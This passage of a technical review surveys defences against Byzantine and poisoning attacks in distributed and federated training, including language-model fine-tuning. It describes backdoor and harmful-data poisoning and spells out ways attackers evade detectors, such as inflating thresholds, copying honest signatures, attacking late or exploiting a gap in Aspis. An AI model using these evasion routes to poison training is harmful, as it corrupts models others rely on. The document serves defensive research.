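The filter's first layer needs 64 weights for every parameter of the model it protects. This is manageable for a small image classifier, but large language models have billions of parameters. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained in a run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. An RGCF filter for it would need about 4.6 trillion weights in its first layer (64 × 72 billion), which would take up 9.2 terabytes at 16 bits each. Training the filter would take even more memory, because the Adam optimizer, which Chirra and colleagues used, stores two more numbers for every weight.

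Compression would reduce the computation but not the storage. Participants in the Covenant run sent only 64 of every 4,096 entries of their pseudo-gradients. The first layer could skip the missing entries and use about 72 billion of its weights for each message. But participants make a new choice of entries each round, so the server would still have to store all 4.6 trillion weights. A fixed random projection, such as the one Shestakov and colleagues used to score compressed gradients, could shrink the filter's input, but Chirra and colleagues did not try this.

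Each new model design needs a new filter, because the filter's input must match the model's parameters. To train the filter, the server has to simulate a training run of the full model on trusted data. For a large language model, this simulation could take an enormous amount of compute even if it covered only part of the run.

Chirra and colleagues suggested using the filter to train an autocomplete model on text from laptops and phones, where new data keep arriving. A small control group of users known to be honest would supply the trusted data for the filter. These users could not produce enough text to train the model fully, so the server would still need gradients from everyone else. The experiments did not test whether a filter trained on such a group would accept gradients from people who write differently.

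The paper is still a preprint, unrevised since January 2023. In August 2024, the computer science bibliography dblp listed no conference or journal version on its page for Kalyan Varma Nadimpalli. Chirra and colleagues published their code, but no independent replications or citations by later papers are known.

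## Do other trained detectors recognise attacks they have not seen?

Trained detectors can recognise attacks that were not in their training data, but mostly when the new attack is conspicuous or resembles a familiar one. RGCF is a supervised detector, which learns from labelled examples of honest and malicious gradients. Its only malicious training examples were random noise, yet it stopped three other attacks, although it may have recognised most of them by the length of their gradients. A one-class detector learns only what honest gradients look like and rejects anything that does not fit.

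### The trade-off in one dimension

Suppose a detector reduces each gradient to a single score, which varies with a standard deviation of 1. Ordinary honest workers score 0 on average, and the simulated attackers used for training score +4. A supervised detector puts its boundary halfway, at +2. A one-class detector, which is trained without examples of attacks, might reject any score more than 2 away from 0. The table shows how many gradients each detector would reject.

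| Source of the gradient | Average score | Supervised detector | One-class detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary honest worker | 0 | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| Simulated attack | +4 | 97.7% | 97.7% |
| New attack | −4 | almost none | 97.7% |
| Honest worker with unusual data | −3 | almost none | 84% |

The supervised detector misses the new attack because it learned from its training examples that only high scores are malicious. The one-class detector catches the attack but also rejects most gradients from the honest worker with unusual data. Widening its limits to ±4 would reduce those false rejections to 16%, but it would then accept half the gradients from either attack. Each detector would reject only about 16% of the gradients from an attack with an average score of 1.

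### Learning what honest updates look like

Most trained detectors are designed for federated learning, so they examine pseudo-gradients, or updates for short. In *Learning to Detect Malicious Clients for Robust Federated Learning*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2020) built an early one-class detector from a variational autoencoder. An autoencoder is a neural network that compresses its input into a short code and tries to rebuild the input from it. The variational kind samples the code from a distribution that depends on the input. After training on honest examples alone, the network rebuilds similar inputs accurately and unfamiliar ones poorly. An update is therefore more suspicious if it has a larger reconstruction error, which is the difference between the original and the rebuilt version.

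The server produced honest examples by training the same type of model on public data and recording its weights at every step. The detector took a random sample of entries as input instead of the full vector, so it did not need to grow with the model as RGCF's filter does. In each round, the server rejected every update whose reconstruction error was above that round's mean.

Li, Cheng and colleagues tested the detector with 100 workers per round, of which between 20 and 50 were malicious. They used two sets of handwritten characters and a set of tweets. The table gives the detector's F1 scores, which have a maximum of 1.

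| Dataset | Added noise | Sign flipping | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST (characters) | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| MNIST (digits) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Sentiment140 (tweets) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 |

The detector had seen none of these attacks in training. Most workers in the MNIST test had examples of only two digits, so the detector also worked despite considerable differences between workers' data. With 30 attackers among 100 workers, an F1 score of 0.87 could mean that it rejected about nine honest workers or accepted about seven attackers.

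The moving threshold rejects updates with above-average errors, even when every worker is honest. If the errors are symmetric around their mean, the server rejects half of the updates. Li, Cheng and colleagues found that this had a negligible effect on accuracy, probably because plenty of updates remained. But a worker whose data always give it an above-average error would never contribute to the model.

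Attackers can also raise the threshold, which is the mean error. Suppose seven honest workers have errors averaging 1.5 and three attackers have errors of 10. The mean is about 4, so the server rejects all three attackers. If one of them sends an update with an error of 1,000, the mean rises to about 103, and the server rejects only that update. Li, Cheng and colleagues argued that attackers cannot learn the threshold in advance because it depends on every update in the round, but attackers can raise it without knowing it.

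They also argued that an update must differ drastically from honest ones to do much damage. The "A Little Is Enough" attack is a counterexample, but they did not test it.

The later paper *FedUP* (2025) describes FedCVAE, another detector based on reconstruction error. It also argues that existing detectors fail against a malicious majority because they need an honest majority for comparison. Detectors trained on trusted data do not always need one. If eight attackers have errors of 10 and two honest workers have errors of 1, the mean error is 8.2, so a server that rejects errors above the mean still rejects all eight attackers.

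### Learning from the opening rounds

GShield learns from the workers themselves, so the server needs no trusted data. Instead, Sameera, Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, assumed that nobody attacks during the first 5, 10 or 15 rounds. In each of these rounds, the server takes the part of every gradient that belongs to the model's last layer and computes the cosine similarities between workers. It then splits the workers into two clusters and treats the larger, denser one as honest. The mean μ and standard deviation σ of the similarities in that cluster, averaged over the opening rounds, define normal behaviour. From then on, the server accepts a worker with similarity score s only if

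|s − μ| / σ ≤ z

where z is a fixed limit. If μ = 0.5, σ = 0.1 and z = 2, it accepts scores from 0.3 to 0.7.

Sameera and colleagues tested GShield with 50 workers, half of whom took part in each round. The attackers relabelled examples of one class as another, and the main measure was how many examples of the targeted class the final model still classified correctly. With five opening rounds and a quarter of the workers malicious, the results were:

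| Dataset | GShield | Krum, median, trimmed mean and FLAME |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 77% | below 1% |
| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 84% | 53–60% |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 92% | 81–89% |
| EMNIST (digits) | 98% | 85–87% |

FLAME is a defence that clusters updates, shortens long ones and adds noise. GShield had no examples of label flipping to learn from, so these tests measure its response to a new attack, but they cover only one kind of attack.

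GShield's standard of normality may also become outdated. If two honest gradients share a signal of length s and each contains independent noise of length r, their cosine similarity is about s²/(s² + r²). This is 0.5 when signal and noise are equally long, but falls to 0.2 if the signal halves as the model converges. With the limits of 0.3 and 0.7 above, the server would then reject honest workers. GShield performed well in experiments of 50 or 100 rounds, but the problem could get worse in longer runs.

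GShield can also exclude honest workers with unusual data. During the opening rounds, it excludes the smaller cluster even though every worker is assumed to be honest. Sameera and colleagues designed it this way to remove low-quality updates as well as malicious ones, but a hospital with unusual patients could fall into the smaller cluster even if its data were good.

### Learning from simulated attacks

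A detector can also learn what particular attacks do to a group of updates. In *Robust Federated Learning with Attack-Adaptive Aggregation*, Wan and Chen (2021) used data held by the server to simulate attacks, then trained a neural network on the labelled updates. The network is based on attention, a mechanism that weights inputs by their relevance to a query. Unlike RGCF, the network assesses each update relative to the others in the round.

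The server first compresses the updates layer by layer, using principal component analysis to keep only the directions in which they differ. It takes their coordinate-wise median as an initial estimate q. Two small networks, Q and K, then transform q and each update xᵢ, and the server computes

sᵢ = cos(Q(q), K(xᵢ)) and wᵢ = exp(c·sᵢ) / Σ exp(c·sⱼ).

Training pushes sᵢ towards +1 for honest updates and −1 for malicious ones. The server sets any weight below half an equal share to zero, averages the updates using the remaining weights, and repeats the process with this average as the new q.

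The experiments use c = 10, which brings this close to outright classification. An honest update with a score of 1 gets about 485 million times the weight of a malicious one with a score of −1. The cut-off is also strict. When nine of ten workers score 1, the server discards the tenth if it scores below about 0.93.

Wan and Chen tested attacks absent from training more directly than most. They trained separate versions of their detector on a backdoor attack, on sign flipping and on both, then tested each against both attacks on CIFAR-10 with ten workers. They measured the backdoor by its success rate, where lower is better, and sign flipping by the model's accuracy, where higher is better.

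| Attacks in training | Backdoor success, 1 attacker | Backdoor success, 4 attackers | Accuracy under sign flipping, 1 attacker | Accuracy under sign flipping, 4 attackers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 6.8% | 13.0% | 70.5% | 59.8% |
| Sign flipping | 8.7% | 34.2% | 70.8% | 66.6% |
| Both | 7.6% | 38.0% | 70.9% | 44.7% |

With one attacker, it hardly mattered which attack the network was trained on. With four attackers, an unfamiliar attack did noticeably more damage, although the backdoor success rate of 34% was still much lower than the 91% under plain averaging. Wan and Chen attributed the transfer to overlap between the attacks. Sign flipping changes every entry of an update, so a network trained to detect it also monitors the entries that a backdoor affects.

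Training on both attacks gave the worst results with four attackers. Wan and Chen suggested that learning to detect one attack can cause false alarms under the other, which makes the network more conservative. Training on more attacks may therefore not be enough to produce a general detector.

Wan and Chen also moved the backdoor's trigger, a pattern of red pixels in the top left corner of an image, and changed its spacing. The defence still worked with one or two attackers among ten, but not with three or four. When several workers share an unfamiliar trait, the network cannot distinguish an attack from honest images with an object in that part of the picture. For attacks unlike those in training, they recommended a smaller c, which reduces false rejections but also weakens the defence, since the method becomes a plain average at c = 0.

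### Choosing weights by reinforcement learning

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Sophisticated Poisoning Attacks with RL-based Aggregation in Federated Learning*, used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which actions earn a reward. Their method, AdaAggRL, tries to infer what data each worker used. For image models, the server searches for 16 artificial images that would produce an update similar to the worker's. It then computes four numbers:

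- how closely the artificial images reproduce the worker's update
- how similar they are to the worker's earlier images
- how similar they are to the average over all workers
- how similar the worker's earlier images are to that average

The learned policy sets how much each number counts towards a worker's score and where the cut-off falls. Workers below the cut-off have no influence in that round, and repeated low scores reduce a worker's weight in later rounds. The policy's reward is the fall in the model's loss.

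The experiments used 100 workers, 20 of them malicious. One of the four attacks was itself learned through reinforcement learning. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy under this attack was 75% with AdaAggRL, 65% with FLTrust and at most 12% with the other methods. Accuracy with AdaAggRL was also about 75% under the other three attacks, which included inner product manipulation.

However, the policy had already encountered the learned attack in training. Wang and colleagues first trained the attack against other defences and trained AdaAggRL to resist it. They then refined the attack against AdaAggRL and adjusted the defence again before the final evaluation. The evaluation therefore shows that the defence can adapt to a strong attack it has trained against, but not how it would respond to an unfamiliar one.

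AdaAggRL relies on honest workers' data looking similar from round to round. An attacker could imitate this by training faithfully on a fixed set of false data. Wang and colleagues found that malicious workers' reconstructed data could be stable but unusual, so the comparison with other workers matters. That comparison could also penalise an honest worker with unusual data. Reconstructing data from updates raises a privacy concern, although Wang and colleagues limited the search to keep the reconstructed images unrecognisable.

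### Why whole language-model updates are hard to classify

Updates to a language model can contain billions of entries, and the large variation among honest updates can hide a small malicious change. Suppose an update has one million entries with independent, normally distributed noise of variance 1, and an attacker adds 1 to a thousand of them. The expected squared distance from the honest mean rises from 1,000,000 to 1,001,000. The squared distances of honest updates have a standard deviation of about 1,400, so an increase of 1,000 does not stand out.

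The attack is easy to detect if the server looks only at the thousand affected entries, because their expected squared distance doubles from 1,000 to 2,000, while the normal variation is only about 45. But it is hard to know which entries to examine before seeing the attack.

*FedLNS* (Li, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses the changes in the normalisation layers' parameters during a worker's training as that worker's signature. These layers occur throughout a language model and keep the numbers passing through it on a steady scale. Each layer has a trained multiplier for every number, and some also have a trained offset. A model with 64 such layers, each 4,096 numbers wide and without offsets, has only 262,144 of these parameters, even if it has billions in total.

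FedLNS, published in August 2026, needs neither labelled attacks nor trusted data. The server screens updates in three steps:

1. It stores the latest signature from every worker it has seen and finds the median of each entry, along with the typical distance from that median.
2. It expresses each current signature in units of that distance. A worker's deviation score is the median size of the resulting numbers.
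3. It checks whether one or two bell-shaped clusters describe the current signatures better, using a criterion that penalises extra parameters. If one cluster is enough, it accepts everyone. Otherwise, it keeps only the cluster with the lower deviation scores.

The stored signatures matter because a single round can have a malicious majority even when the whole population does not. Li, Park and colleagues used 200 workers and sampled 20 per round. With 80 malicious workers, more than half of the sample is malicious in about one in nine rounds. If the server compared workers only within such a round, it could keep the wrong group. The server therefore waits until it has signatures from 100 workers before it starts updating the model.

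In the experiments, malicious workers replaced every word or word fragment the model was meant to predict with a random one. The table compares the model's perplexity under FedLNS with its perplexity under the best of six other methods, which include Multi-Krum, the median and FLAME, when 40% of workers are malicious. Perplexity measures the model's uncertainty, so lower is better.

| Model | Similar data: best other method | Similar data: FedLNS | Uneven data: best other method | Uneven data: FedLNS |
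|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-style | 1,450 | 1,282 | 1,580 | 1,287 |
| BERT-style | 726 | 698 | 732 | 658 |
| LLaMA-style | 229 | 217 | 233 | 220 |

FedLNS did best in all six comparisons, and uneven data did not obviously hurt its performance. But a model with a perplexity of 1,282 is as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 1,282 options, and even without attackers the GPT-style model only reached 1,247. These models had learned little, so it is unclear whether the results apply to capable ones.

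The theoretical case for using normalisation layers is also limited. Li, Park and colleagues proved that changes to these layers' parameters directly affect which words the model prefers, but this is true of many other parameters, and the proof does not show that every harmful update detectably changes the normalisation layers. An attacker could copy an honest worker's normalisation changes and alter everything else. Li, Park and colleagues excluded attackers who imitate honest signatures from their threat model.

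### Supervised detection for fine-tuning

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine-tunes a language model by leaving each original weight matrix W unchanged and adding the product BA of two much smaller matrices. Workers train and send only these small matrices, so a detector has fewer parameters to examine. In *Safe-FedLLM*, Tao, Tian and colleagues (2026) trained a supervised detector on the changes in B in the model's first layer. The detector scales these changes to length 1 and uses logistic regression to estimate the probability that they are malicious.

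Logistic regression failed in RGCF's setting, where the simulated attackers sent noise in random directions. In *Safe-FedLLM*, the malicious workers all train on harmful conversations, which can push B in a consistent direction that a linear classifier can detect. Every run also starts from the same pretrained model, so a direction that indicates an attack in simulation is more likely to indicate one in other runs.

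The random starting value of A still matters because the gradient for B is proportional to G·Aᵀ, where G is the gradient for the full matrix. The same training data therefore change B differently when A is different, so workers must start from the same random seed as the detector's training runs. Tao and colleagues also warned that a detector trained for one language model may work poorly on another.

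The tests covered three versions of the defence on Llama 3.1 8B, with three of ten workers malicious. On a test of whether the model avoids harmful answers, plain averaging scored 91% without attackers and 52% with them. The best of seven other defences reached 62%, while the three versions scored between 84% and 92%. The best version scored 94% when half the workers were malicious. The detector had been trained on other conversations from the same datasets, so the attacks were familiar to it.

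The comparison put methods that need an honest majority at a disadvantage. The server sampled only three workers per round, and at least two of them were malicious in 18% of rounds. Krum's guarantee, which Multi-Krum builds on, requires at least five workers to tolerate one attacker, so it could not apply.

The detector became less precise as training changed the model. Two versions therefore stopped updating workers' weights after 20 rounds, which would let a worker behave well until then and attack afterwards. In the best-performing version, each worker trains a second, unused copy of the LoRA matrices from a fixed starting point, and the server examines this copy instead. This avoids the loss of precision, but it relies on workers training both copies on the same data. A Byzantine worker could train the examined copy on harmless conversations and send a malicious update for the real model.

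## Can past behaviour or repeated computation identify a malicious worker?

Past behaviour can identify a malicious worker if workers keep the same identities, and repeated computation can do so if the server can give the same data to several workers. A worker is easier to classify than a single gradient because the server receives many gradients from it. As with local momentum, the noise in an honest worker's gradients largely cancels over many rounds, while a consistent harmful bias adds up.

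If a steady bias is z times as large as the noise in one round, the accumulated bias after t rounds is about z√t times as large as the accumulated noise. For an "A Little Is Enough" attack with z = 0.3, this ratio is 3 after 100 rounds and about 9.5 after 1,000.

### ByzantineSGD

Alistarh, Allen-Zhu and Li (2018), in *Byzantine Stochastic Gradient Descent*, used this effect to build a filter with a convergence proof, called ByzantineSGD. Each worker computes one gradient per round, and the server keeps two running sums for worker i:

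Bᵢ = Σ gᵢ,ₜ and Aᵢ = Σ ⟨gᵢ,ₜ, xₜ − x₁⟩

where gᵢ,ₜ is the worker's gradient in round t, xₜ is the model in that round and x₁ is the starting model. B is a vector that adds up the gradients. A is a single number that shows whether the worker tends to push the model back towards its starting point or away from it.

The server needs A because some harmful errors cancel in B. Suppose the model starts at 0 and then alternates between +1 and −1. An attacker adds −1 to its gradient when the model is at +1, and +1 when the model is at −1. The server steps against the gradient, so both errors push the model away from 0. They cancel in B, but each one lowers A by 1.

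In every round, the server carries out four steps:

1. It adds the new gradients to the workers' sums.
2. It finds the median of the A values. For B, it picks a "median worker", which can be any worker whose sum is within a set distance of the sums of more than half the workers.
3. It permanently removes any worker whose A or B is too far from these reference values. It also removes any worker whose latest gradient is too far from a median gradient, chosen in the same way as the median worker.
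4. It updates the model with the gradients of the remaining workers.

The distance limits come from a concentration bound, which states how far a sum of random errors is likely to stray from zero. If each error has length at most V and is zero on average, the sum of t errors is longer than V√(2t · log(2/p)) with probability at most p. Alistarh and colleagues applied this bound to all honest workers and all T rounds at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every honest worker's B stays within

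2V√(TC), where C = log(16nT/δ),

of the sum that exact gradients would give. Any two honest workers are therefore within 4V√(TC) of each other, and Alistarh and colleagues used this distance as the limit for B. The limit for A is D times as large, where D is the furthest the model may move from its starting point.

More than half the workers are honest, so every honest worker qualifies as the median worker. A Byzantine worker can also qualify if its sum is close enough to the honest workers' sums. An honest worker on the far side can then be up to 8V√(TC) away from the median worker, and the server would remove it. The proof in the March 2018 manuscript therefore needs a small repair, which is to double the limit for removal. This changes only the constants in the results.

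With ten workers, 10,000 rounds, V = 1 and δ = 1%, the doubled limit is about 3,500. An honest worker's sum typically drifts by 100 or less, so false rejections are very unlikely. An attacker with a steady error of length 1 would cross the limit after roughly 3,500 rounds, but one with an error of 0.3 would not cross it within the 10,000 rounds.

The proof does not require the server to catch every attacker. It measures the harm that worker i does by adding up ⟨gᵢ,ₜ − ∇f(xₜ), xₜ − x*⟩ over the run, where x* is the best model. This sum equals

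(Aᵢ − A₀) + ⟨Bᵢ − B₀, x₁ − x*⟩

where A₀ and B₀ are the sums that exact gradients would give. A worker that passes the tests on A and B can therefore do harm of order DV√(TC) at most over the whole run. Averaged over the rounds, this shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, apart from the logarithm in C.

### What the attackers cost

For a smooth convex loss, ByzantineSGD brings the loss within ε of its minimum after a number of rounds of order

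1/ε + 1/(nε²) + (b/n)²/ε²

if we ignore logarithms and constants that depend on the problem. The first two terms are the cost of ordinary SGD with n honest workers, and the third is the cost of the attack. Alistarh and colleagues also proved that every algorithm needs on the order of 1/(nε²) + (b/n)²/ε² rounds when up to a tenth of the workers are Byzantine. Their proof uses two losses with slight slopes in opposite directions. With too few rounds, attackers can make the gradients from one loss look like those from the other.

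With 100 workers, ten of them Byzantine, the second and third terms are equal, so the attack roughly doubles the number of rounds. If a tenth of the workers remain Byzantine, adding more workers shrinks only the second term, so even a huge cluster would be at most about 100 times as fast as one honest worker.

ByzantineSGD avoids the error floor that noisy gradients cause in methods that ignore workers' histories. But this result depends on strong assumptions: the loss is convex, fewer than half the workers are Byzantine, and all honest workers draw their data from one distribution. If honest workers' data differ persistently, the differences add up over time just as an attacker's bias does, so a longer record makes it more likely that an honest worker is rejected.

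The theorem also assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout. An attacker that is removed but can rejoin under a new identity starts with a clean record and can do the same harm again. Behaving well at first gains an attacker little, because the limit on its total error stays the same. However, it can still concentrate its attack in the last rounds. This matters because practitioners usually keep the last model, whereas the theorem limits the effect on the average of all the models from the run.

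### SafeguardSGD

ByzantineSGD's guarantee does not cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In *Byzantine-Resilient Non-Convex Stochastic Gradient Descent*, Allen-Zhu, Li and colleagues (2020) found a simple attack that defeated ByzantineSGD when they trained an image classifier. Depending on the run, the server removed most of the honest workers, training diverged, or the final model was very poor.

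The replacement, SafeguardSGD, drops A and keeps two versions of B, one summed over a short window of rounds and one over a longer window. The short window ensures the loss falls while the gradient is large. The long window ensures the model leaves saddle points, where the gradient is zero but the loss can still fall in some direction. The server removes a worker if either of its sums is too far from that of a median worker. The limit is twice the distance used to choose the median worker.

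SafeguardSGD reaches a point where the gradient is no longer than ε after a number of rounds of order

((b/n)² + 1/n) / ε⁴,

again ignoring logarithms and constants. The proven number of rounds for finding an approximate local minimum is d times as large, where d is the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with ten workers, four of them Byzantine. Training with only the honest workers' gradients gave 91.7% accuracy.

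| Attack | SafeguardSGD | Geometric median | Krum | Zeno |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Little Is Enough | 92% | 22% | 21% | 33% |
| Sign flipping | 92% | 60% | 57% | 22% |
| Label flipping | 92% | 83% | 83% | 92% |
| Gradients from 1,000 rounds earlier | 91% | 74% | 62% | 77% |
| Reversed gradients, scaled by 0.6 | 89% | 23% | 12% | 74% |

SafeguardSGD caught none of the attackers who flipped labels or sent old gradients, but these attacks did almost no harm. The last attack in the table was designed to stay just within SafeguardSGD's limits, and it lowered accuracy by about two percentage points. When the attackers raised the scale to 0.7, the server caught some of them in some runs, and accuracy returned to 92%. The comparison favours SafeguardSGD somewhat, because its limits came from a trial run on an honest worker. Krum's guarantee also does not cover four attackers among ten workers.

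In another test, an attacker behaved honestly for half a pass through the data and then began the "A Little Is Enough" attack. Its distance from the median worker started to grow in proportion to time, while an honest worker's grew only with the square root of time, so the server soon detected it. The server can also readmit every worker at regular intervals. This lets it use workers that have recovered from a temporary fault and tolerate changes in which workers are Byzantine, if the changes happen when workers are readmitted. However, removed attackers can then attack again in each new period.

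### Comparing a worker with its own past

*FLDetector* (2022) describes a detector for federated learning that compares each worker's update with a prediction from that worker's earlier updates. An honest worker with unusual data can therefore pass if it behaves consistently. The prediction is

ĝᵢ,ₜ = gᵢ,ₜ₋₁ + H · (xₜ − xₜ₋₁)

where H approximates the curvature of the loss, meaning how quickly its gradient changes as the model moves. The server estimates one H for all workers from the recent history of the model. A worker's suspicion score is its prediction error, relative to the other workers' errors, averaged over ten rounds. If the scores form more than one group, the server uses k-means, a standard clustering method, to split the workers in two and classifies the group with the higher scores as malicious.

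In the following example, the model has one parameter, which moves from x = 1 to x = 0.9, and H = 1. There is no mini-batch noise.

| Worker | Sent at x = 1 | Predicted at x = 0.9 | Sent at x = 0.9 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, with loss x²/2 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Honest, with loss (x − 2)²/2 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −1.1 | 0 |
| Honest, with loss 3x²/2 | 3.0 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Attacker that reverses the gradient of x²/2 | −1.0 | −1.1 | −0.9 | 0.2 |
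| Attacker with invented data and loss (x + 1)²/2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 0 |

The second worker passes, although a test on trusted data with loss x²/2 would reject its gradient. The third worker is also honest, but its data give a steeper loss, so it gets the same error as the attacker that reverses its gradient. The last attacker passes because it computes its gradients correctly from false data.

An attacker can also make its updates consistent without inventing a dataset. *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) describes such an attack, which makes FLDetector ineffective. A worker that attacks only occasionally also benefits because each bad round drops out of its score after ten rounds.

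### Watching reported losses

A method from January 2026 monitors the workers' training losses instead of their gradients. Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu (2026), in *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection*, had each worker report its average training loss along with its update. The server computes how much the loss ℓ has changed since the previous round:

Δ = |ℓₜ − ℓₜ₋₁| / ℓₜ₋₁

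It flags a worker if Δ is very large, or if Δ is very small while the loss is still high. The server then gives that worker's updates less weight for a fixed number of rounds. If the server detects no new anomaly in that time, it restores the worker's full weight.

Bhaskar and colleagues tested the method on MNIST with five workers, one of them malicious. After 20 rounds, the model's accuracy was 84%, compared with 41% for plain averaging. The paper describes an attacker that reports false losses, but plain averaging ignores reported losses, so the attacker must have done something else to reduce the accuracy of plain averaging. The paper does not explain what the attacker did.

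The method relies on the losses that workers report, so an attacker can send a reversed gradient and avoid being flagged by reporting a loss that falls as smoothly as an honest worker's. Even a flagged attacker can offset its reduced weight by sending a larger update. Bhaskar and colleagues left collusion and fake identities to future work.

### Majority votes on the same computation

If the server owns the training data, it can assign the same gradient computation to several workers. Their results should match, so the server doesn't have to determine whether a difference comes from noise, unusual data or an attack.

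Suppose three workers receive the same mini-batch, whose correct gradient is 0.8. If one is malicious and sends −50, the server receives 0.8, 0.8 and −50, and the majority vote returns 0.8. If two are malicious and both send −50, the vote returns −50. Because three workers compute each gradient, the total computation for a given number of training examples triples.

When attackers are scattered at random, voting greatly reduces their influence. If a tenth of the workers are Byzantine, they have a majority in about 2.8% of groups of three and 0.9% of groups of five. To guarantee the correct result wherever the b attackers are, the server needs 2b + 1 copies of each computation, or 11 copies for five attackers. DRACO, an earlier replication-based method, has this requirement.

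Rajput, Charles and colleagues (2019) accepted in *DETOX* that attackers would win a few votes, and used a robust aggregation rule to limit the damage. DETOX divides the workers into random groups, takes a vote within each group and then combines the winning gradients in two stages. In their experiments, 45 workers, five of them Byzantine, formed 15 groups of three. The attackers make up 11% of the workers, but with random groups they would control an average of only 0.43 of the 15 groups, or 2.9%.

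Under the "A Little Is Enough" attack, DETOX raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 44% to 86% with the coordinate-wise median, and from 45% to 80% with Multi-Krum. Although each worker processed 96 examples per round instead of 32, rounds were up to three times faster, largely because the server had fewer gradients to aggregate.

DETOX keeps the same groups throughout training, so attackers who know the groups can choose which machines to take over. With 15 workers in five groups of three, four attackers can control two groups by putting two machines in each, which gives 27% of the workers 40% of the votes. Six attackers can control three of the five groups. In *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training*, Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy (2022) tested six attackers placed this way on a linear regression problem, and DETOX failed in all 100 runs.

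### Finding the liars by their disagreements

DETOX corrects individual gradients but does not track which workers sent the wrong ones. *Aspis* (Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy, 2021) uses overlapping groups to identify the malicious workers. It creates one task for every possible group of r workers. With seven workers and r = 3, there are 35 tasks. Each worker computes 15 of them, and every pair of workers has five tasks in common.

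The server links two workers if they agree on all their common tasks. Honest workers always agree, so they form a clique, a set in which every pair is linked. If there is a single largest clique, the server accepts its workers and rejects the rest. It then takes one accepted worker's gradient for each task and averages these gradients. If several cliques tie for largest, it takes a vote on each task and applies the coordinate-wise median to the results.

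Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 are malicious. If each sends false gradients on all its tasks, it disagrees with every honest worker, and the server rejects all three. The server then loses only the task that all three share.

The attackers do better if they coordinate. If they send identical false gradients, but only on tasks that do not involve worker 7, they agree with one another and with worker 7 but disagree with workers 4, 5 and 6. This gives two cliques of four, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, and the server cannot tell which one is honest. It falls back on voting, and the attackers win 10 of the 35 votes: nine on tasks that two of them share with worker 4, 5 or 6, and one on the task assigned to all three attackers. According to Konstantinidis and colleagues, b attackers can corrupt at most half as many tasks as there are ways to choose r workers from 2b, whatever their strategy. For three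 attackers among 15 workers, this limit is 10 of 455 tasks, or 2.2%.

The published rule appears to have a gap, however. Suppose the attackers also agree with worker 6 and lie only on tasks shared among themselves and workers 4 and 5. Workers 1, 2, 3, 6 and 7 now form the only clique of five, so the server rejects honest workers 4 and 5 and accepts all three attackers. The results of ten tasks are again false, but the server now takes a plain average, which the attackers can shift as far as they like. The server can prevent this by rejecting a worker only if it disagrees with more than b others. An honest worker disagrees with at most b others, so this test never rejects it.

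Konstantinidis and colleagues used this safer test in Aspis+, a 2022 extension they developed because the original method creates too many tasks. With r = 3, the original method needs a mini-batch of at least 455 examples for 15 workers and 161,700 for 100 workers, and very large mini-batches often produce worse models. Aspis+ uses a carefully chosen subset of the groups. For seven workers, this reduces the number of tasks from 35 to seven, and every pair of workers still shares one.

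Aspis+ also uses past behaviour. The server shuffles the workers among the groups every round and records their disagreements over a window of rounds. In experiments with randomly chosen attackers, the server identified all of them within about five rounds. The method assumes that the same workers are Byzantine throughout most windows, and its designers did not analyse the worst-case choice of attackers.

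Aspis and its extension still require about r times as much computation as training without replication. They also work best when honest workers return exactly the same numbers, but workers running different chips or software may not. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy suggested grouping similar answers when rounding errors occur, but this would let an attacker hide a small error within the permitted difference.

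Replication does not work with private data. A hospital cannot send its patients' records to two other hospitals so they can check its gradient. DETOX and Aspis require a server that holds the whole dataset, which rules out ordinary federated learning.

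## What do a filter's mistakes do to convergence?

How much a filter's mistakes harm convergence depends on how often it makes them, what the accepted malicious gradients contain, and whose honest gradients it rejects. Accepting one malicious gradient can undo the progress from many honest ones, whereas a false rejection wastes a single honest gradient. Published theory covers only parts of this problem. The derivations and worked examples below are original unless attributed to a source.

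### Error rates and the average update

Suppose a share q of the workers is malicious, and the filter rejects honest gradients at a rate r and accepts malicious ones at a rate a. Honest gradients equal the true gradient ∇f on average, and whether the filter rejects one does not depend on its value. Every attacker sends −s · ∇f, the true gradient reversed and scaled by s.

If the server asks one random worker per step, as in RGCF, it receives and accepts an honest gradient with probability (1 − q)(1 − r). It receives and accepts a malicious one with probability q·a. Otherwise the model stays where it is. The expected update is therefore

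E[u] = ((1 − q)(1 − r) − q·a·s) · ∇f.

With small steps, the model improves on average only if

(1 − q)(1 − r) > q·a·s.

The same condition applies if the server adds up the accepted gradients from all workers, because the expected sum points in the same direction.

If q = 0.9 and r = 0.1, then 100 of every 1,000 gradients are honest and the filter accepts 90 of them. Suppose it also accepts 10% of the 900 malicious gradients, which is another 90. With s = 1 the two groups cancel exactly, so training makes no progress even though the filter classified 900 of the 1,000 gradients correctly. With s = 10, nine accepted malicious gradients are enough to cancel the 90 honest ones, so training makes no progress even when the filter is 98.1% accurate.

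The table shows the rate that false acceptance must stay below when the filter rejects 10% of honest gradients.

| Malicious workers | s = 1 | s = 10 | s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | no limit | 36% | 3.6% |
| 50% | 90% | 9% | 0.9% |
| 90% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.09% | 0.009% |

False rejections of this random kind only slow training down. A filter that catches every attack but rejects half the honest gradients needs twice as many steps as a perfect filter. A false acceptance does as much harm as s false rejections, so the server should reject a gradient if its probability of being malicious exceeds 1/(1 + s).

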